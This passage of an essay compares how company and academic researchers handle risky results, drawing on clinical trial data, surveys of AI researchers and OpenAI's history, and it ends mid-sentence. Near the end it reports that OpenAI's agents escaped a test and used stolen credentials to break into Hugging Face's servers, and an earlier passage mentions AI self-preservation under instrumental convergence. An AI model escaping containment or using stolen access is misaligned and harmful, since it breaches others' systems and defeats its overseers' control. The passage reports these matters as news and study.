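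Companies may worry more about annoying the FDA, since they need its approval to sell their drugs. The agency has lately put more pressure on individual sponsors, sending noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). But the FDA does not publish a running count of who complies, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run by Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science that keeps one.

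### Complying with the law and still biasing the evidence

A company can post every result on time and still give doctors a misleading picture, because it decides which trials to run. Suppose a new drug works better than a placebo but slightly worse than an older, cheaper drug. The company runs five trials against a placebo and posts all five. A university compares the two drugs directly and never posts the result. The company has a perfect reporting record and the university has the worst possible one, but patients choosing between the drugs most need the university's result.

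A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, found signs of bias in studies sponsored by manufacturers. The review drew on 75 papers comparing studies with different sponsors. Manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely than others to report that a drug or device worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Poor technique does not explain the gap, since these studies were about as sound as others on most standard measures and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was receiving which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did.

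Part of the difference may be innocent. Companies abandon many weak drugs early, so the drugs that reach a large trial should succeed more often. The choice of comparison also matters. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that significant results were more common in company-sponsored trials and trials with an inactive comparator, such as a placebo. Neither explanation accounts for conclusions that go beyond the results.

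Doctors now depend more on evidence that companies choose to produce. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that industry sponsored a growing share of the studies supporting new drug approvals in the United States between 2016 and 2024. From 2017, the most common number of supporting studies per approval was one.

The FDA can order a company to study a product further after approving it, but the company has little commercial reason to hurry, because the product is already on sale and the study might reveal a danger. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found many such studies behind schedule or overdue. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 report from a society of regulatory specialists, is more favourable. It reports that companies had completed the studies required or promised at approval for nearly nine in ten drugs,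 and had made most of the results public. These findings can both be true, because a company can complete a study years late and Hilzenrath also looked at medical devices. The delay still matters to patients who take the drug in the meantime, even if the company eventually publishes everything.

### Academics who delay or refuse

University scientists also withhold results, for both credit and money. In 1997 David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of 2,167 academic life scientists. About 20% had delayed publishing by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for patents, protecting a scientific lead, and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. About 9% had refused to share results with other university scientists.

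Commercial involvement was associated with more secrecy. Academics who were turning their research into products had about three times the odds of having delayed publication, and more than twice the odds of having refused to share. Industry funding for research was linked much more weakly to secrecy, with the odds of delay about a third higher. The survey cannot show whether commercial involvement led to secrecy, since people who already guarded their results may have been more inclined to start a business.

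Credit was more prominent in a 2002 survey by Eric Campbell and colleagues, who asked geneticists about requests for data or materials behind published work. Twelve percent had refused such a request in the previous three years. Of those who had withheld something, 80% said producing it took too much effort, 64% were protecting a junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% were protecting their own. Effort is an easy excuse, but many also admitted worrying about credit.

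These surveys mostly concern cell lines, methods and data. Few of the refusals would have hidden a hazard, but they could still make errors harder to find. In Campbell's survey, 28% of geneticists said they had been unable to confirm published research because someone had denied them access to data.

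## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

An AI researcher can believe that advanced AI might kill everyone, support a law to slow it down, and still go on building it. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly measured worry and support for policies rather than willingness to make personal sacrifices. They also tend to include few people from frontier labs, whose decisions matter most, though recent interviews partly make up for this.

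### Machine learning researchers in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of people whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They invited 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. The answers predate ChatGPT by three years and are dated, but Zhang and colleagues compared academic and industrial researchers on an unusually wide range of questions.

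AI researchers in one survey rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). They gave the highest scores to scientific associations (2.12) and an international research body like CERN (2.08), which had little control over AI. OpenAI scored 1.50, Microsoft 1.43, DeepMind 1.37, Google 1.35 and Facebook 0.58. Researchers who distrusted companies did not necessarily want governments in charge, since the US government scored only 0.94.

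A majority of respondents (59%) agreed that research institutions should review possible harms before publishing risky work. Zhang and colleagues defined such a review as a discussion of at least an hour that included the lead and senior authors and could change what they published. This requirement would restrict researchers, but the burden on most of them would be small. Only 22% thought that scientists must always share the trained model, compared with 84% for a general description of the methods. This might reflect caution about misuse, but keeping a model private also protects a company's product.

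| | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of making AI safe and aligned with human values (0 to 3) | 2.36 | 2.38 |
| Importance of preventing critical AI failures (0 to 3) | 2.57 | 2.53 |
| Trust in Google (0 to 3) | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Trust in Microsoft (0 to 3) | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| Support for research on lethal autonomous weapons (−2 to 2) | −1.31 | −1.29 |
| Support for research on surveillance for intelligence agencies (−2 to 2) | −0.19 | −0.54 |

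Most of these differences are tiny. The largest is over surveillance, which industrial researchers opposed more than academics did. With so many questions, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that company researchers will build whatever somebody pays for.

The survey may understate the differences between academic and industry researchers. About 80% of respondents worked in academia and 35% in industry, so at least 15% worked in both and were counted in both groups. Academics were also more likely to reply, and engineers who build products are less likely to publish at these conferences. The results suggest that researchers who publish hold similar views wherever they work, but offer little evidence about the views of a company's other technical staff.

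### How worried researchers are

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field repeatedly, found considerable concern about extreme outcomes. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Some people gave very large numbers, which raised the mean well above the median.

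Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He argued that asking the question in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics also refused, the figures are too high. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, so even a modest number of refusals could have changed the figures.

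In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They tried to avoid leading respondents by using an open question to ask what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, fewer than mentioned malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Most respondents (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

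These results are less contradictory than they look. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues allowed only one answer, so they didn't record anyone's second-biggest worry, and they counted worries about alignment and control separately, at another 4%. But their results are good evidence that extinction was not most researchers' main worry in 2024. A researcher who seldom thinks about a danger is unlikely to stop work because of it, whatever probability they would give it if asked.

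Expectations about the pace of progress matter for the same reason. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, the median forecast for AI that could do any task better than people was 2061, so a researcher who believed it had little reason to pause then. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. AI has advanced so quickly since then that some respondents have probably changed their minds on both questions.

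Few of these results distinguish researchers at companies from those at universities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) does, but it had only 111 respondents, of whom about 18 worked in industry and 10 in AI safety research. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
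| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

People in industry were slightly more dismissive of catastrophic risks than academics, but also slightly less likely to call safety work a waste of time. With 18 people, neither difference means much. The safety researchers stand out, but most of them came through a single fellowship programme, and people who worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in safety research.

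Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but the overlap shows that people can agree researchers "should be concerned" without committing to much.

Field thinks some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. For example, 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and sceptics may have seen no reason to read about the idea.

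### Frontier lab staff on automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research themselves. Such systems might design better successors, which would design better ones still. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, including seven researchers at frontier labs, four who had left one, and nine academics.

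Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive. All the lab researchers said their colleagues discussed it regularly, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised it themselves. Academics had often thought about it much less.

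If commercial work made people blind to danger, we would expect the opposite pattern. The interviewees offered several explanations:

- People in the labs had watched earlier predictions of slow progress fail.
- Academics had learned to distrust big promises about AI, and one said that a colleague who raised such scenarios might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".
- Those who believed most strongly in rapid progress had often left universities to join the labs.
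- Labs that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

The last explanation means that talk of danger can be good for business, since investors are drawn to a technology that might transform the world. The second suggests that academic incentives can discourage people from voicing concern. One lab researcher said academics feared they would lose funding if they talked about the subject. What people say about risk therefore depends partly on what their employers and colleagues reward, so the difference between the groups is only a rough guide to how worried they are.

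The people who took automated AI research most seriously worked at the companies trying to achieve it, so taking it seriously is a poor guide to whether a researcher will show restraint. Some may have thought that they could make it safer from inside, or that somebody else would do it anyway. Field and colleagues did not ask them what would make them stop.

On policy, the interviewees were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Critics said that a precise limit would miss the real danger, a vague one would be impossible to enforce, and checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Almost everyone favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company had automated its research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of AI research, half expected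 labs to keep them for internal use and only a fifth expected public release, so outsiders might learn little without such reports.

Transparency would give governments more information without requiring anyone to stop. Some interviewees preferred it because they were unsure how AI would develop, which is a sensible reason. But it also burdens researchers much less than a limit that could end their projects, and their support for it does not show how they would react to such a limit.

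### The engineering mindset

Of these studies, *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) provides the best evidence on curiosity. Nathan and Hyams interviewed 15 researchers and technologists in companies, universities and civil society organisations for 30 to 80 minutes each. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology, four fifths were in the United States, and more than a third were at the top of their fields.

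Nathan and Hyams found what they call an "engineering mindset", in which researchers are so interested in understanding something or making it work that they have little interest in how society should govern it. One AI researcher was happier "just focusing on understanding and building stuff". Another, a senior figure, would have preferred never to think about policy because it was "boring and distressing". A third did not much care about applications and wanted to know "what thinking is about".

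Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark was about people who already knew the danger. The engineering mindset can take effect earlier, by keeping researchers from learning enough about a danger to knowingly ignore it. In the earlier arithmetic on pausing, a researcher with this mindset might never estimate the harm, H. The mindset may also be easier to correct, because an employer or funder can require researchers to examine risks that bore them. One interviewee, however, described a motive closer to Oppenheimer's, saying that the "joy and pleasure of discovery" is so powerful that scientists will always find a reason to continue.

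Nathan and Hyams also noticed that interviewees tended to describe the engineering mindset as a problem that other people had. Many had detailed opinions about policy and presented themselves as exceptions among colleagues who had none. They were often most critical of fields close to their own. One interviewee who had seen rules develop for DNA synthesis was amazed that protein design had nothing similar.

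This pattern could leave a technology ungoverned while it is still easy to change. At that stage, the people building it have the most influence but prefer to think about the technical problem, while the people who worry about it work in a neighboring field and have little say. Nathan and Hyams call this "Collingridge misalignment", after David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that a technology may be too entrenched to reform by the time it has developed.

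The interviewees mostly attributed their fields' culture to incentives, especially money. Several said technical work paid best and so drew the most capable people away from policy. One described experts leaving Washington for better salaries in California. They spoke more favorably of academic incentives. A microbiologist pointed out that scientists who break the rules lose their funding. When pressed on how to make AI safer, a senior academic who also had a role in a company suggested regulating big technology companies.

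This lenient view of academia seems mistaken. Most of the academics whom Greene and colleagues surveyed said that career pressures discouraged life scientists from considering risks, and structural biologists do worse work when racing for credit. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees did criticise academic habits, warning that announcing a dangerous new technology makes other academics want to explore it. People may notice the incentives of other workplaces more readily than their own, just as they noticed the failings of neighbouring fields.

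These interviews cannot show whether company researchers are more or less cautious than academics. Nathan and Hyams found people partly through their own contacts and earlier interviewees, chose them for variety, and say the sample is not representative. If three of five company researchers and five of ten academics had shown no interest in policy, that would not be evidence that the two groups differ in general. Nathan and Hyams suggest two explanations for why so many interviewees saw themselves as exceptions. Scientists may care about policy more than their colleagues realise, or those who care may have been more willing to talk.

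The study is mainly useful for showing how curiosity could affect safety without anyone choosing to be reckless. It does not show how common this is, or whether the same researchers would have behaved differently if they had cared less about the problem and more about their salaries.

### Why researchers left universities

Comparisons between companies and universities also depend on who has moved from one to the other. In the summer of 2016, Work interviewed 12 machine learning researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain about choosing between the two, for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016).

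Researchers in both companies and universities gave freedom as a main reason for choosing where to work. Those in companies liked having large datasets, powerful computers and help from engineers, and many were glad to stop applying for grants. One found commercial pressure on their research weaker than the academic pressure to produce the next paper. Others preferred universities because they could choose their own problems there. Two had recently found that freedom in a company could be lost. One was going back to academia after their employer turned to short-term work for clients, and the other had returned after their company laid off their whole research group.

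Several of the company researchers did not sound strongly motivated by commerce. One felt guilty about working for a large corporation and thought academia nobler. Another hoped never to become someone who cared about companies. One interviewee had left a nonprofit organisation for a company partly to avoid military money, which was also part of Hinton's reason for moving in the 1980s. These researchers may have played down the attraction of high pay, but their other reasons are plausible. Curiosity can lead a researcher to join a company if companies have the best computers.

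Most of the 12 expected the movement from academia to industry to reverse when companies lost interest in AI, as had happened before. The movement was already large at the leading labs. *Nature* estimated in 2016 that DeepMind employed at least 144 researchers and had hired 65% of them directly from academia. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote that AI research was rapidly becoming privatised at the time of their 2024 survey.

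The movement of researchers from universities to frontier labs changes both groups. If those who expect rapid progress join the labs, the universities will look more sceptical even if nobody changes their mind. The mix of motives can shift too. In a survey of about 700 neural network researchers, published in 1990, people who had entered the field during a boom gave more weight to funding and financial rewards, while those who had entered earlier were more likely to stress its intellectual appeal. If the same is true of the present boom, a survey from 2019 may be a poor guide to the motives of the people frontier labs have hired since.

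### What researchers would give up

Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring researchers' willingness to make personal sacrifices. They asked researchers whether they opposed certain military projects, and asked those who did what they would do if their own organisation took one on. The table gives shares of everyone who answered about each project.

| | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Military logistics |
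|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed other researchers' doing the work | 74% | 41% | 14% |
| Would avoid working on it | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Would raise concerns with a superior | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Would sign a petition | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Would resign or threaten to resign | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Would speak out publicly in the media or online | 25% | 14% | 3% |

Researchers are less willing to act on an objection when doing so requires more personal sacrifice. Three quarters opposed research on autonomous weapons, but fewer than a third said they would resign or threaten to. That figure probably overstates how many would have left, because threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, most respondents worked in universities that were unlikely to build weapons, and people tend to be braver in questionnaires than in practice. The 2007 survey of life scientists was better in this respect, because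 respondents reported what they had already done.

Actions that take little effort can still work if enough people join in. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for computer vision, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But Google could give up one contract without changing its main business. Asking a frontier lab to stop improving its models is a much bigger demand, and signing a letter, as frontier lab staff did in July 2026, is much easier than stopping work.

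A proposal from May 2026 suggests a better test, which is to survey frontier lab researchers about what would make them act on their concerns and then offer them a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for a certain number of months, but only if enough researchers across the leading labs promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the company.

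The condition matters because many people might stop together who would never stop alone. Suppose that 1,000 researchers work on frontier models. Fifty would stop for three months whatever anyone else did, another 200 would stop if at least 200 people did, another 350 would stop if at least 500 did, and the remaining 400 would never stop. (These numbers are invented.) If the pledge takes effect at 500 signatures, the number willing to sign is

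50 + 200 + 350 = 600,

which is enough. Without the pledge only 50 people stop, too few to bring out anyone else. A survey that simply asked researchers whether they would stop work might find 5% willing, when 60% would do so under the right conditions.

Asking researchers the same question several times, with one detail changed each time, could also help to separate their motives. None of these surveys has done this for decisions about pausing.

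| Change to the offer | What it would mean if many more people agreed to stop |
|---|---|
| Their employer keeps paying them | Loss of income was holding them back |
| Rival labs stop too | They feared losing the race, or thought stopping alone was pointless |
| They can work on an equally interesting safety problem | They did not want to give up absorbing work |

The second row mixes two explanations, so a survey would have to ask whether people thought a pause by their own lab would reduce the danger. It should also ask about income in some detail. Some foreign researchers in the United States would have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor their visas if they lost their jobs, and they might refuse to stop for reasons unrelated to greed.

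Signatures on a pledge would be better evidence than survey answers, but still imperfect. Someone who is sure the pledge will never take effect can sign it without giving anything up. Anonymity protects signatories from their employers, but it also makes the pledge easier to break and makes it harder to check that they work at the labs.

The threat of a walkout may also weaken with time. One professor told Field and colleagues that companies would need fewer researchers once AI could improve itself. A lab whose models do most of its research could continue for months without many of its staff, so researchers who wait for stronger evidence of danger might walk out too late to slow it down.

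## OpenAI's change from research nonprofit to company

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donors instead of investors. By April 2026 it was worth about $800 billion, according to Euronews (2026). Surveys compare people who work under different incentives, but OpenAI is a single organisation whose incentives changed. Its documents record much of what it promised about stopping, publishing and refusing work.

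### What the founders promised

*Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) stated the organization's goal as advancing AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors including Elon Musk and Sam Altman had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. It would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The founders hoped that this goal and structure would matter most to the best people in the field, so the statement also served to recruit people who cared about more than pay.

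The founders warned that AI could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly, but they did not say when they would pause, disclose a hazard or decline work. They did hint that safety might limit what they shared. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces a copy of their announcement that says AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely".

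In private, the founders already expected to become more secretive. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI released the email in 2024 during a legal dispute with Musk. Sutskever wrote it three years before OpenAI took on investors, so he cannot have been trying to protect their profits.

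The OpenAI Charter of 2018 publicly predicted that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less. It also pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Typically, this would apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Keeping the promise would have meant giving up both credit and income. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough to help, and it is easy to judge a rival's safety harshly.

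### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learned to write by predicting the next word in a large collection of web pages. It could produce several coherent paragraphs on a familiar subject, though OpenAI needed a few attempts to get a good sample. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* explained that the laboratory was withholding the full version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller model, but not the training data or training code.

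OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, and said it was not sure its decision was right. It wanted to limit how many organisations had the model at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. From May, it released larger versions in stages and shared the largest ones privately with outside researchers. A Cornell University team asked people to rate how credible the models' writing was, on a scale of up to 10.

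| Released in 2019 | Parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. By November, other groups had released larger models. The nine-month delay therefore probably prevented little harm, but it led to research on misuse and detection that an immediate release would not have required.

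Researchers disagreed at the time about why OpenAI had withheld its full language model. Some called the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). EFF, a digital rights organisation, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model but refused access to academics, who could have studied the dangers. It also complained that OpenAI had listed possible risks without rigorously assessing them, and worried that companies, which already had commercial reasons to keep their data and code secret, would use safety as an excuse. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that developers had to consider how people would misuse what they released.

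The researchers lost little by withholding the full model. They could keep studying it, and they already had credit for the work from their paper. The flu researchers of 2011 faced a harder choice, because their papers contained the details that alarmed people.

Money is harder to rule out as a motive. OpenAI had no product to protect, but it announced a for-profit arm less than four weeks later, so it must have been preparing to approach investors when it showed the model to journalists. Still, a publicity stunt would not have needed nine months of work with outside researchers, or ended with OpenAI giving the model away. Sincere caution, with some enjoyment of the attention, seems the more likely explanation.

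With later models, it became harder to tell whether OpenAI was acting out of caution or commercial interest. From 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model, which let it charge customers and cut off anyone who misused the model. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI still published reports on the hazards of its main models.

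### The for-profit arm

*OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), a post from March 2019, explained that OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. OpenAI therefore created a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Employees would get shares much like those of a start-up, which gave researchers whom the founders had recruited with a mission a commercial motive as well.

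The founders tried to keep the profit motive from determining important decisions. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Those directors could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Employees and investors signed papers, marked with a large purple box, accepting that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their stake. At the time, OpenAI had about 100 staff and said it was not working on commercial products.

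These rules dealt with conflicts of interest on the board but did nothing about the company's growing need for money, or about what employees might do if the board used its power.

### The November 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

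Employees had been about to sell shares to investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed, so many employees stood to lose a lot of money. Signing the letter also carried little risk, since nobody would have to leave if the threat worked. Microsoft had publicly offered to match their pay, which reduced the risk further, but it was unclear whether the offer would replace the money from the share sale. Money was one reason employees wanted to keep the company together, but they had others.

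Some of these reasons were personal. Altman had helped recruit many of the staff, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, resigned in protest at Altman's dismissal. As more staff signed, those who refused also became a small and conspicuous minority. A late signature is therefore weaker evidence of a person's own views than an early one.

In the letter, the employees appealed to the mission, accusing the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They complained that the directors had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". Under the 2019 papers, the directors could have been right, because their duty was to the Charter and not to the company's survival. The employees were threatening to take their work to an ordinary corporation with no such Charter. They may have sincerely believed in the mission, but if so,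 they thought it depended more on keeping this group together than on nonprofit control.

Distrust of the board best explains how quickly the revolt grew. The directors gave employees no example of Altman's lack of candour. One of them, Helen Toner, said the following year that he had misinformed the board about safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Employees might have acted differently if they had heard this in November. Instead, they saw the board endanger their company without explaining why, which even employees with no shares would have found hard to accept.

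The employees' revolt over Altman's removal is poor evidence that researchers chose money over caution, because nobody had asked the employees to pause anything. Emmett Shear, who served briefly as interim chief executive, said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm's review reached the same conclusion in March 2024. The revolt did show that the board could not easily use its legal power to stop the company, because the employees could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

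### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement forbade signers to mention that it existed. Employees already had a duty to keep technical secrets, so a wish to withhold hazardous detail cannot explain the new restriction, which mainly covered opinions.

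Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, though Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back shares. OpenAI said it had never done so. It dropped the practice within days and released most former employees from their promises. The threat could still have kept former employees quiet, but nobody knows how many had held back.

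Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in spring 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, though he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept the shares because OpenAI later changed the policy. This is one of the few cases in which the amount a researcher was willing to give up in order to speak is known. Most people with a family would find it hard to give up that much to keep the right to criticise a former employer.

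Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones all signed anonymously. The other two came from Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbade criticism about risk, to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to directors, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

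### The restructuring and the stop-and-assist pledge

OpenAI's need for capital kept growing. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School. In late 2024 other investors put in $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business with no cap on profits. By then its leaders would have been under pressure to restructure, regardless of their own wishes.

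OpenAI (2025) defended its plans to California's attorney general by stressing its "deep commitment to its social mission". It completed the change in October 2025, and the new company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint directors, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model on safety grounds. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, says the change kept some protections, including oversight by attorneys general and the pledge to help a safer rival, but removed others, including nonprofit control of AGI once it is developed.

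OpenAI also shortened its mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version no longer mentions safety. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that the omission would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. He may be right about the law, but the wording is weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct, since the company still mentioned safety when it discussed its mission online.

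The pledge to stop competing matters more, because it committed OpenAI to an action. According to Index.vn, the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 omit this pledge. By then several companies were close rivals, and helping one of them would have meant giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI still showed some restraint later that year, when it paused some training.

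OpenAI also became less inclined to turn customers away. Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company replaced that ban with narrower ones. In February 2026, Euronews reports, OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War, filling a gap left by a dispute between the government and Anthropic, a rival AI company. Some users boycotted ChatGPT in response. The deal may reflect a sincere change of view about national defence as well as a wish for revenue, but it shows that one company's restraint can achieve little when a competitor will take the customer.

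### Two resignations in 2026

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, after two years of work on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. OpenAI had begun to test advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes the essay in which she explained her decision. She worried that users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and that advertisers could exploit that information, though she did not object to all advertising.

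OpenAI had promised to keep advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow the rules but feared later ones would not, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* adds that an expected stock market listing would increase the pressure for revenue. Hitzig suggested using income from business customers to pay for free access, or giving an independent body real power over users' data.

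Her argument was more about market pressure than greed, and it was a prediction, so it cannot show that OpenAI broke a promise. Her resignation is better evidence of her own priorities, since she gave up work that she thought was leading to harm.

David Robinson made a broader criticism in an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety practices.

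Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then fixing them. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). The staged release of GPT-2 had relied on a similar method of learning from each version. That was reasonable when the worst likely outcome was more spam, but it is much less so for systems that can break into other people's computers. Engineers like trial and error for its own sake, and companies like it because it gets products to market, so the habit could have come from curiosity, commerce or both.

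### The October 2026 firings

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

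OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI has not made the details public, and it did not link the firings to METR.

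In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they never knowingly went beyond their jobs. Their accounts differ from one person to the next:

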